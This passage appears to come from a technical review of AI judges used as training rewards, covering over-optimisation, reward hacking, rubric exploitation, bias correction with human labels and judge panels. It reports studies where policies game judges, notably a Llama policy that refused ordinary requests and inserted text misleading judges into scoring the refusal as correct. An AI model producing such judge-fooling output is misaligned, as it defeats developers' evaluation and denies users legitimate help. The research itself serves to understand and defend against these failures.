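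More recent results suggest that the benefit still varies between base models. Wang and colleagues trained two models with DPO on UltraFeedback's AI labels. After training, Llama 3.1 8B beat the version it started from in 65 percent of comparisons, but Qwen3 8B did so in only 56 percent. The researchers didn't test whether imitating the model that supplied the labels would have worked better.

Imitation also doesn't protect a policy from the strong model's biases. In the preference leakage experiments, student models seemed to pick up more of a judge's preferences by imitating its answers than by learning from its labels. If the strong model answers a context-dependent request badly, a policy that imitates it will learn the bad answer directly.

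## What happens when a policy is optimised against a judge

A judge's error rate can rise during training even if the judge never changes, because the policy starts writing different answers. Suppose a judge's only mistake is to accept a certain kind of confident but empty answer. If the policy writes such an answer once in 1,000 attempts, the judge is 99.9 percent accurate. But the judge rewards the empty answer whenever it comes up, so the policy writes it more often. Once half of the policy's answers are of this kind, the judge is wrong half the time.

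Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, and over many thousands of attempts that includes answers the judge overrates. The policy can learn to produce such answers without any intention to deceive. Beyond some point, further training raises the score while the quality it was supposed to measure gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

### The true score rises, then falls

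Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), working at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed true scores for many answers, which would have been too expensive to get from people, so they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller preference models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model and checked the policy's answers with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell.

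One of their two methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the small model picks its favourite. For this method, the true score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting policy and $d$ is the distance from it. (The distance is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers.) The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how much the small model's errors cost as the policy moves away. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2 and is back to zero when $d$ is 4. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

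Larger preference models and more labels led to better true scores. The larger of the two policies tested didn't make the problem worse, since true scores for both peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the preference model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for instance, the policy may keep adding length well past the point where it helps. Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking high scores then partly picks answers whose errors happen to be positive. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, the true score would keep rising, but only half as much as the small model's score.

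Bai and colleagues saw over-optimisation in Constitutional AI. Policies they trained for too long became overly harsh in response to harmful requests, or added stock reassurance to most of their replies, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The firmer or kinder reply may well have been better in any single comparison, but the preference model probably extended that preference too far. Besides varying the principles and softening the labels, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers. This seemed to help, though they judged the improvement only by reading the results.

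The same thing can happen when a model trains on stored pairs instead of against a live judge. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used an AI judge's labels to train a very small model on Chinese essays of about 300 characters. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68 percent of the pairs on which it was consistent. After DPO on 240 pairs, the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 75. Adding a term that also trained the model to imitate the preferred essays raised the median to 156.

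### Which errors the policy finds

A flaw in the judge does no harm if the policy never produces an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, use this to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. For each type of bad answer, they calculate its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, $p$ is the share of answers that are of this type, and $f$ is the share of answers of this type that the judge accepts. If the policy writes 256 answers per step and 2 percent have a flaw that the judge accepts half the time, answers with that flaw are rewarded about 2.6 times per step. If another flaw appears in 0.2 percent of answers and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, answers with that flaw are rewarded only about 0.5 times per step. The policy should therefore find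 the first flaw sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

The researchers trained a small policy on mathematics problems with seven different judges, which compared its answers with a reference. The prediction was correct in all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited the judge, as the policy began with the type that had the highest exposure. That type also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs.

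A judge's accuracy on ordinary tests was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge happened to be more lenient towards a few kinds of empty answer that accuracy tests rarely include.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a bad answer that the judge accepts gets the largest advantage when no other answer succeeds, as happens on problems the policy can't solve. In a group of eight, a rewarded answer has a standardised advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one rewarded, and about 0.5 if six are.

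However, the small policy almost never wrote such answers by itself. Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune it to produce them, and without this fine-tuning no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. A longer run would give a policy more chances to find them on its own.

The flaws that matter don't have to look odd, either. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics with judges that had no reference answer. The table shows the smaller policy's results over 150 steps, on problems it hadn't trained on.

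| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

In a control run with correct rewards, this policy ended at 32 percent, so the declines can be attributed to the judges but the failure to improve cannot. The larger policy did gain about five points with correct rewards, but no detectable amount with any judge.

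Many of the wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent solutions with a small error. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Even the strongest judge in the table accepted it.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before a policy was trained against them generally stayed more reliable during training, but there were exceptions. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B were almost equally good at this beforehand, and at first accepted 27 and 28 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers. Late in training, they accepted 86 and 76 percent.

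### Training on reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, is the most thorough comparison of judges used in training. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues but used language models throughout. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, treating its scores as correct. It scored answers to a wide range of everyday requests from 0 to 9.

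The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores, using about 164,000 examples. Some became non-reasoning judges, which give a score immediately. Others became reasoning judges, which first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores, then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers then used the judges' scores as the reward to train three policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. During this training, the gold standard scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

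Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most eventually earned the full 9 points from their own judge while their gold-standard scores dropped. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and dropped later, but they still dropped. The researchers also trained the Llama policy on the 14B judge with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it hacked the judge at all four penalty strengths they tried. Giving the same judge a rubric written by the gold standard for each request didn't prevent hacking either.

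By contrast, policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges succeeded on the study's own measure. Their gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then increased sharply.

In all 100 answers the researchers inspected, the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge declined an ordinary request and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, already had instructions to mark down any answer written to manipulate the score. The researchers rewrote those instructions several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

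The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6 percent, behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4 but ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. On the hard prompts, it scored only 39.1 percent. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, almost level with o3. It also relied on deceptive answers. The policies based on the two Qwen models didn't do as well on the benchmark.

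The reasoning judges probably learned the gold standard's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so answers that misled them also misled the gold standard. A non-reasoning judge has more weaknesses that the gold standard doesn't share, so the gold standard can catch answers that exploit them. The study didn't test this explanation directly. The result with GPT-4.1 suggests that more than one model has the weakness, although GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same company.

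The policies with high scores may be more worrying for a developer. When policies hacked the non-reasoning judges, their gold-standard scores dropped, which made the problem visible. The high-scoring policies deceived the gold standard and seemed to improve on every automatic measure, including a public benchmark. People discovered the deception by reading the answers.

### Test agreement and training value

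Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold standard on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, but gives more weight to larger differences on the 0–9 scale. The table gives alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies trained on it |
|---|---|---|
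| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | High gold-standard scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | High gold-standard scores |
| 8B, the same but with medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, lower on average |
| 8B, reasoning without the gold standard's examples | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

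A developer who chose a judge by agreement would have picked the 14B non-reasoning judge over the 4B reasoning judge and ended up with policies that the gold standard rated far worse. Three of the judges had an agreement of about 86, but each led to a different result.

The test couldn't reveal these differences because its answers came from a pool of existing models, none of which had been optimised for high scores over hundreds of steps. On ordinary answers, a judge can match the gold standard's scores using surface features alone, but those features may stop tracking quality once a policy learns to produce them to raise its score. A judge that imitates the gold standard's reasoning probably has to rely more on the features that the gold standard uses.

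*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a similar gap between judges used to detect cheating on programming tasks. The judges were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones remained more reliable during it. Reasoning improved one judge and made another worse.

### Rubrics in open-ended tasks

Rubrics should make hacking harder. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that hacking often arises because a single number compresses a complicated goal too much, and that scoring separate criteria leaves a policy fewer loopholes. Some training results are encouraging. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a policy that graded its own answers against rubrics improved on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written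 by physicians, though the researchers tested it on nothing else. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), rewards also rose on examples held out from training, but they came from the same judge used in training, which the researchers had not yet compared with people or other judges.

Two studies did use independent judges, and both found hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o mini, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. In others it was gpt-oss-120b, which agreed on 92 percent in each field. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

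| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the runs with GPT-4o mini as the judge, most of what the policy appeared to be learning was not real. The medical policy trained with this judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the last checkpoint.

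The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They passed a criterion when the answer met only part of it, credited a claim the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion asked for. Splitting a vague judgment into specific criteria evidently doesn't make each criterion easy to judge.

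A better judge also can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model to the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

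The likely cause is that 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as facts and warnings, which are easier to list than every way an answer can go wrong. The policy therefore earned points by adding material, and its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, but it gives some reason for concern about rubrics that mainly reward coverage, like the one in *MedConstBench*.

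The judges without rubrics may have had biases of their own, but the usual bias toward longer answers would have favoured the trained policy.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline over time. They trained Qwen3 8B with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the same answers every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72 percent. On research questions in science, the score from Claude fell from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent. GPT-4o mini clearly grades more generously, but a constant difference in generosity would not make one score fall while the other rose.

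Their remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single criterion is a constant target. This reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. On the science questions, Claude's final score was about 53 percent with the remedy and 46 percent without it.

### Stopping early

If the true score peaks and then falls, a developer can stop training at the peak. In the science runs of Yang and colleagues, stopping near step 200 would have kept a score of 67.5 percent even without their remedy, far more than the remedy preserved by step 600. But the training judge's score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising after the true score peaks. The developer needs a second measure that the policy isn't optimising. This can come from an expensive judge, since it only has to grade occasional samples.

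Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. While training is teaching the policy to follow the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together. In runs with the weak judge, the probabilities stopped converging within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

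A penalty for drifting from the starting model is an indirect way of stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that it made the true score level off sooner but didn't improve the score at a given distance. Developers then have to decide how much drift to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from the number of labels. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

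$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled pairs and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more drift brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, labels help slowly: going from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs raises the achievable gain by only about 12 percent. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but it assumes that the labels are right apart from random noise. A judge with a systematic bias would leave less room than the formula suggests.

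Stopping early also depends on a second measure that the policy can't exploit. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the gold-standard score was still high at the end, so a developer watching it would have seen no reason to stop.

### Refreshing the judge

Developers can also pause, label some of the policy's latest answers, retrain the preference model on them and continue. The policy's new tricks then appear in the data that the preference model learns from. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit on the assumption that their curve for reinforcement learning starts afresh each time. Splitting a run into $k$ equal rounds adds

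$$\beta d \log k$$

to the final true score. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round is worth less than the one before.

Later experiments broadly agree with this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, with shrinking gains, but that a policy often couldn't recover from over-optimisation in an early round. Restarting each round from the original model avoided that problem but limited how far the policy could improve. *VeriFine* (2026) alternates between improving the judge and the policy on tasks about physical situations. The policy's score under a fixed evaluator rose from 60.6 to 67.7 in the first round, to 70.6 in the second and to 71.6 in the third. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead rewrites the rubric's criteria during training in response to the policy's errors.

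How much refreshing helps depends on where the new labels come from. In the calculation by Gao and colleagues, they come from the true standard. If they come from an AI judge, retraining leaves that judge's systematic errors in place.

### Longer reasoning by the judge

The experiments by Liu and colleagues give the best support for having judges reason longer. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B reasoning judge, whose reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Agreement with the gold standard rose with reasoning length, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and policies trained with the judge that reasoned least showed the most severe hacking.

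But reasoning alone was not enough. Policies still hacked the 1.7B reasoning judge, though less severely than its non-reasoning counterpart. They also hacked judges that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without the gold standard's examples. Policies trained against an ordinary Qwen3 4B, which reasoned but had no special training as a judge, improved very little. Longer reasoning also requires a lot of computation, because the judge has to assess every answer the policy writes. The researchers gave the reasoning judge as many processors as the policy, and judges that compared pairs of answers would have taken about six times as long.

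A different approach lets the judge consider an opponent's arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), two copies of the policy debate and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each copy has an incentive to point out the other's deceptive claims, which the judge might otherwise miss. The researchers track hacking as a fall in the judge's accuracy during training.

The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, had no such help when it assessed the deceptive Llama policy, but it did run at its highest reasoning setting. In the judgment that Liu and colleagues reproduce, it bases its assessment on the answer's false justification, reports finding no manipulation, and awards 9 out of 9.

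## Correcting a judge with human labels and better training

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Llama policy's trick fooled the training judge, the gold standard and GPT-4.1 before people discovered it by reading the policy's answers. Human verdicts can reveal errors that AI judges share, but they cost far more than AI verdicts, so a developer might have a few hundred human labels and tens of thousands of AI labels. The developer can use the human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it, or to train a better judge.

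### Subtracting the judge's bias

Suppose a judge compares 10,000 pairs in which one answer is longer, and picks the longer one in 6,000. People then label 400 similar pairs, and the judge labels the same 400:

| | People prefer the longer answer | People prefer the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the longer answer | 178 | 62 |
| Judge picks the shorter answer | 2 | 158 |

People preferred the longer answer in 180 pairs, or 45 percent, while the judge picked it in 240, or 60 percent. If the developer adds the human labels to the 10,000 AI labels, 59 percent of the combined labels favour the longer answer, and the policy still learns to write long answers. The developer can instead use the 400 pairs to measure the judge's bias, which is 15 points, and subtract it from the judge's 60 percent to get 45 percent.

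The human labels alone would also have given 45 percent, but with a margin of error of 4.9 points. Adding the AI labels narrows the margin to 3.8 points, which would otherwise take about 670 human labels. The gain depends on how often the judge agrees with people. Here the judge and people disagreed on 64 pairs, or 16 percent. If they had disagreed on more than about 26 percent, with the same 15-point bias, the combined estimate would have been less precise than the estimate from human labels alone.

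Xia and colleagues apply this kind of subtraction to DPO, where the quantity to correct is the penalty that training tries to minimise.

1. The judge labels the large set of pairs, and the program calculates the average penalty under those labels.
2. The judge also labels every pair that people have labelled.
3. For each of these pairs, the program calculates the penalty once with the judge's label and once with the human label, and takes the difference. The difference is zero when the two labels agree.
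4. The program subtracts the average difference from the average penalty on the large set, and trains the policy on the result.

As a formula, the corrected penalty is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\text{judge}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big[\ell_j(\text{judge}) - \ell_j(\text{human})\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs that only the judge labelled, $n$ is the number that people labelled too, and $\ell$ is the DPO penalty for one pair. The weight $w_j$ allows for human-labelled answers from a different source, such as an older dataset. If a kind of pair is twice as common in the large set as in the human-labelled set, its weight is 2.

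Because $n$ is much smaller than $N$, each disagreement between the judge and a person counts as much as 25 AI labels in the example, whereas in a simple mixture each human label counts only once. The 62 disagreements in one direction and 2 in the other therefore move 1,500 votes from the longer answer to the shorter one. This reduces the longer answer's total from 6,000 to 4,500, or 45 percent of all votes.

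The developer doesn't need to know what the judge's bias is, since the method would correct a bias toward jargon in the same way as a bias toward length. But it assumes that the human labels are correct and independent of one another, and that the prompts in both sets come from the same distribution. The human-labelled pairs must also cover every kind of answer in the large set, because the method can't correct a bias that never appears in them. Under the more favourable of the paper's two sets of conditions, the error due to the human sample grows with the square root of the disagreement rate divided by $n$, so a judge that disagrees with people half as often needs about half as many human labels for the same guarantee.

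Xia and colleagues also propose a version for live training, in which the policy generates new answers at every step. This version gives more weight to human-labelled answers that the current policy is likely to generate, so the estimate of the bias changes with the policy. They keep these weights between 0.8 and 1.25, which limits how much the correction can adjust when the policy has changed a lot.

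### Results on trained policies

Xia and colleagues trained policies on three tasks and deliberately biased each judge. For positive film reviews, the judge favoured the first answer in close cases. For summaries it favoured length, and for dialogue it favoured text it was likely to have written itself. About a fifth of the labels were target labels, which stood in for human ones. These came from a separate scoring model for the reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks. The table gives each DPO-trained policy's win rate against the starting policy's text for reviews and against the dataset's own answers for the other tasks.

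| Task and evaluator | Mixed labels | Corrected labels | Target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, scoring model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

In every case, the correction closed 29 to 55 percent of the gap between mixed labels and target labels. The gains on dialogue could be due to chance, because each of those win rates has a margin of error of almost two points. The live version did less well. On summaries, it beat its mixed-label counterpart by about 4 points according to Haiku but was slightly behind according to GPT-6 Luna, which had supplied no labels. It did better when the researchers added a term based only on the target labels.

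On summaries, correction with target labels for 10 percent of the prompts worked about as well as mixing with target labels for 30 percent. A developer using correction would therefore have to pay people for roughly 1,500 labels instead of 4,400.

The main comparisons leave out a policy trained on the target labels alone. The judges disagreed with those labels on 33 to 37 percent of pairs, so the AI labels may add little. The experiments support correction over mixing, but without that baseline they don't show how much the AI labels contributed. They also don't test the method with real human raters.

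### Choosing which pairs people should label

If a type of request makes up 1 percent of the training data, a random sample of 400 pairs will contain about four examples of it. If it makes up one in 1,000, there is a 67 percent chance that the sample contains none, in which case the correction can't remove the judge's bias on those requests.

A random sample can also make a poor judge look good. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models judged whether feedback was valid. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96 percent of the time but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. If 95 percent of a sample is valid, a judge with these rates is about 92 percent accurate while missing about three quarters of the invalid feedback.

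Developers can avoid this by setting a number of human labels for each kind of request. Suppose they use half of the 400 labels for the kind that makes up 1 percent of the data. They can then estimate the bias on those requests from 200 labels instead of four. To keep the overall average correct, they weight each of these labels by 0.02 and each of the others by 1.98 in the formula. Developers must know in advance which kinds of request matter, and the exceptions in the constitution are a natural place to start. Sending people the pairs on which AI judges disagree is easier, but it misses the errors that the judges share.

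Any deliberate selection of pairs can also bring out a hidden bias. Suppose a judge overrates long answers in chat and underrates them in code by the same amount. In a sample split equally between the two, the errors cancel and the judge looks unbiased. If the developer selects mostly chat pairs because they seem more informative, the labels favour long answers.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, take this into account. Their method chooses which pairs the judge should label, and people label a separate set. It assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the judge's choices follow the same formula with an extra term:

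$$P(\text{judge picks } A) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + b)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores that fit human preferences, and $b$ is the judge's bias on this pair. The method estimates the scores and the bias together. If the better answer is also the longer one in every selected pair, the judge could be choosing it for its quality or its length, and we can't tell which from the judge's labels.

In the simplest case, with one unknown number for human preferences and one for the bias, the useful information is

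$$I_{\text{useful}} = I - \frac{C^2}{D}$$

where $I$ is the apparent information about human preferences, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ is the overlap between them. Suppose two sets of pairs both have $I = 10$ and $D = 10$. With an overlap of 2, the useful information is 9.6, but with an overlap of 8 it is only 3.6. The method selects pairs with little overlap, and gives priority to those that would change the policy's behaviour.

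Du and colleagues tested the method on 49,635 archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 17 judges. They calculated the policy that the estimated scores would lead to, and measured error as its distance from a policy based on a large set of human labels. The error was 59 percent lower than when they chose pairs at random, and 29 percent lower than with a similar method that ignored the overlap. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes, a common approach, made the error almost three times as large as random choice did.

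These gains may matter little in practice. The scores predicted new human choices correctly 58.27 percent of the time, compared with 58.22 percent for random choice. The researchers didn't train a language model on the results. The method also used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI verdicts to learn the judges' biases. In a simulation with little such data, the method that ignored the overlap did better.

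Human labels don't contain the judge's bias, so the same reasoning suggests they would help most on pairs where the judge's verdict is hardest to interpret. If a judge is biased toward long answers, for example, the most useful pairs for people to label would be those in which the longer answer also looks better, because either length or quality could explain the verdict. Du and colleagues did not test this idea.

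### Judges trained on preferences

Correction leaves the judge unchanged, but developers can also train a judge on preference labels so that it makes fewer errors on new pairs. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example with Llama 3.1 8B. The model wrote out its reasoning about each pair before choosing an answer. The researchers then used DPO to favour reasoning that had led to the labelled winner over reasoning that had led to the loser.

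On new pairs from the same dataset, training raised the judge's accuracy from 67.8 to 73.9 percent, about the same as conventional preference models trained on the same labels. The reasoning judge did better on unfamiliar material. After training on a dataset of mathematics, code and logic, a conventional preference model was right on about 94 percent of similar pairs but did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The reasoning judge scored 90.2 percent on similar pairs and 87.2 percent on RewardBench.

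Mahan and colleagues aimed to match human judgment, but UltraFeedback, the general dataset they used, was labeled by an AI model, so that part of the study measured agreement with another model. They didn't train a policy with their judge, and they left reward hacking to future work.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues trained FairJudge, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, in three stages. The model first learned to imitate judgments that included a rubric and written reasoning. It then learned through DPO to prefer verdicts unaffected by the answers' order, length or format. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for reaching the same conclusion whether it scored two answers separately or compared them directly.

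Leaving out any one stage lowered FairJudge's agreement with human labels by 1.1 to 2.8 points. Its separate scores matched its direct comparisons in 65.5 percent of cases, up from 60.6 percent, so the two were still inconsistent about a third of the time. The preferred verdicts in the DPO stage came from a stronger AI judge, whose errors FairJudge may have learned. Yang and colleagues tested FairJudge only on benchmarks.

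Debiasing can improve a judge somewhat without training. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found that one of nine debiasing strategies raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference verdicts by 11.5 points, but the gains for GPT-4o were not significant.

### Learning from written reasons

A preference label records which answer won but not why. A judge trained only on labels gets full credit for picking the right answer for the wrong reason, which judges often did on ContextualJudgeBench. Annotators usually have a reason for their choice, and some datasets include their written explanations.

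*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used such a dataset, in which people explained each choice in one or two sentences. One copy of the model, the student, judges a pair without seeing the explanation. A second copy, the teacher, is given the explanation and assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each point in the student's reasoning. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

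In one pair, an annotator had written that the better answer "correctly includes" something. At the point where the judge names a criterion, the teacher, which had seen this explanation, gave "Correctness" a probability of 0.97, while the student spread its probability over several criteria. Training the student to match such a confident prediction may teach it a particular word instead of the idea behind it. The researchers therefore left out the 70 percent of positions where the explanation made the teacher most confident relative to the student. At many of the remaining positions, the explanation had spread the teacher's probability over more criteria.

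The table compares three versions of a judge based on Qwen3 30B. Chat is from RM-Bench, and the other categories are from RewardBench 2.

| Category | Verdicts only | Explanations, all positions | Explanations, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Focus on the question | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
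| Safety | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |

Explanations helped more where the judge had to decide what mattered than where the criterion was obvious. The lower safety score would concern a developer who wanted to use the judge for harmlessness labels, but it may not be a general effect, because the same judge improved slightly on the safety questions in RM-Bench and a smaller version improved on those in RewardBench 2.

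Hong and colleagues tested the judges by having them choose between answers, though they did not train a policy either. Another model wrote eight answers to each creative-writing prompt, and each judge picked one through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the chosen answers with reference answers. The answers picked by the judge trained on verdicts won 55.6 percent of the time, and those picked by the judge trained on explanations at selected positions won 63.2 percent. This suggests the second judge would reward better answers early in training. The test can't show whether that judge would stay reliable against a policy that had spent hundreds of steps learning to exploit it.

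The method also depends on specific explanations, because one like "This answer is more helpful" gives a judge almost no guidance. For the Holocaust account, an annotator could show the judge which of two conflicting principles should prevail by writing that the user may decide how to share a family story.

### Panels of judges

Developers can also combine the verdicts of several judges. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20 percent of pairs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote removes most of them. But adding judges doesn't help with pairs that every judge gets wrong. The table gives the majority's error rate with and without these shared errors. The last column assumes that all the judges fail together on 10 percent of pairs and err independently on the rest.

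| Number of judges | Independent errors | Shared errors on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Real judges often share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with judges that return a decision and no text. In one comparison, all four judges were wrong on the same 45.8 percent of scored items in a set of graded essays, and the share was 12 to 30 percent on other datasets. In another, the median verdict of three language models never beat the best single judge and was up to 12.8 points less accurate. That comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the researchers chose that judge using the same items.

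The panel was least useful on a judge's confident errors, where a developer would most need it. One of the decision-only judges was confidently wrong on 84 items, and the median of the three language models gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them. The study concerns grading and didn't use the verdicts to train a policy.

Combining several votes from one judge has the same limitation, though it reduces random error. When Mahan and colleagues took the majority of 32 verdicts from their trained judge, its accuracy rose by 1.6 points on familiar pairs and 3.8 points on RewardBench.

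A developer should therefore choose judges by how little their errors overlap as well as by accuracy, and measuring the overlap takes reference labels.

*JuryProbe* (2026) proposes treating some agreement among judges as a warning. It looks for the kinds of factual claims that judges tend to accept together even when the claims are false. When a panel accepts such a claim without a source, the system sends the claim to be checked against evidence. New evidence can correct an error that all the judges share, but adding another judge with the same knowledge probably can't.

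### Auditing a judge

Google published guidance on auditing AI judges in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), it makes three recommendations to developers. The first is to run the judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores vary. Large variation suggests that the rubric is ambiguous. The second is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The third is to use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by having at least two different models assess the same output.

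Comparing a judge with experts is the most informative check, because a judge can be consistent and still biased, as Qwen 3 8B was in the position tests, and a panel can agree on a wrong answer. Correcting agreement rates for chance helps reveal lenient judges like those in AICET's test.

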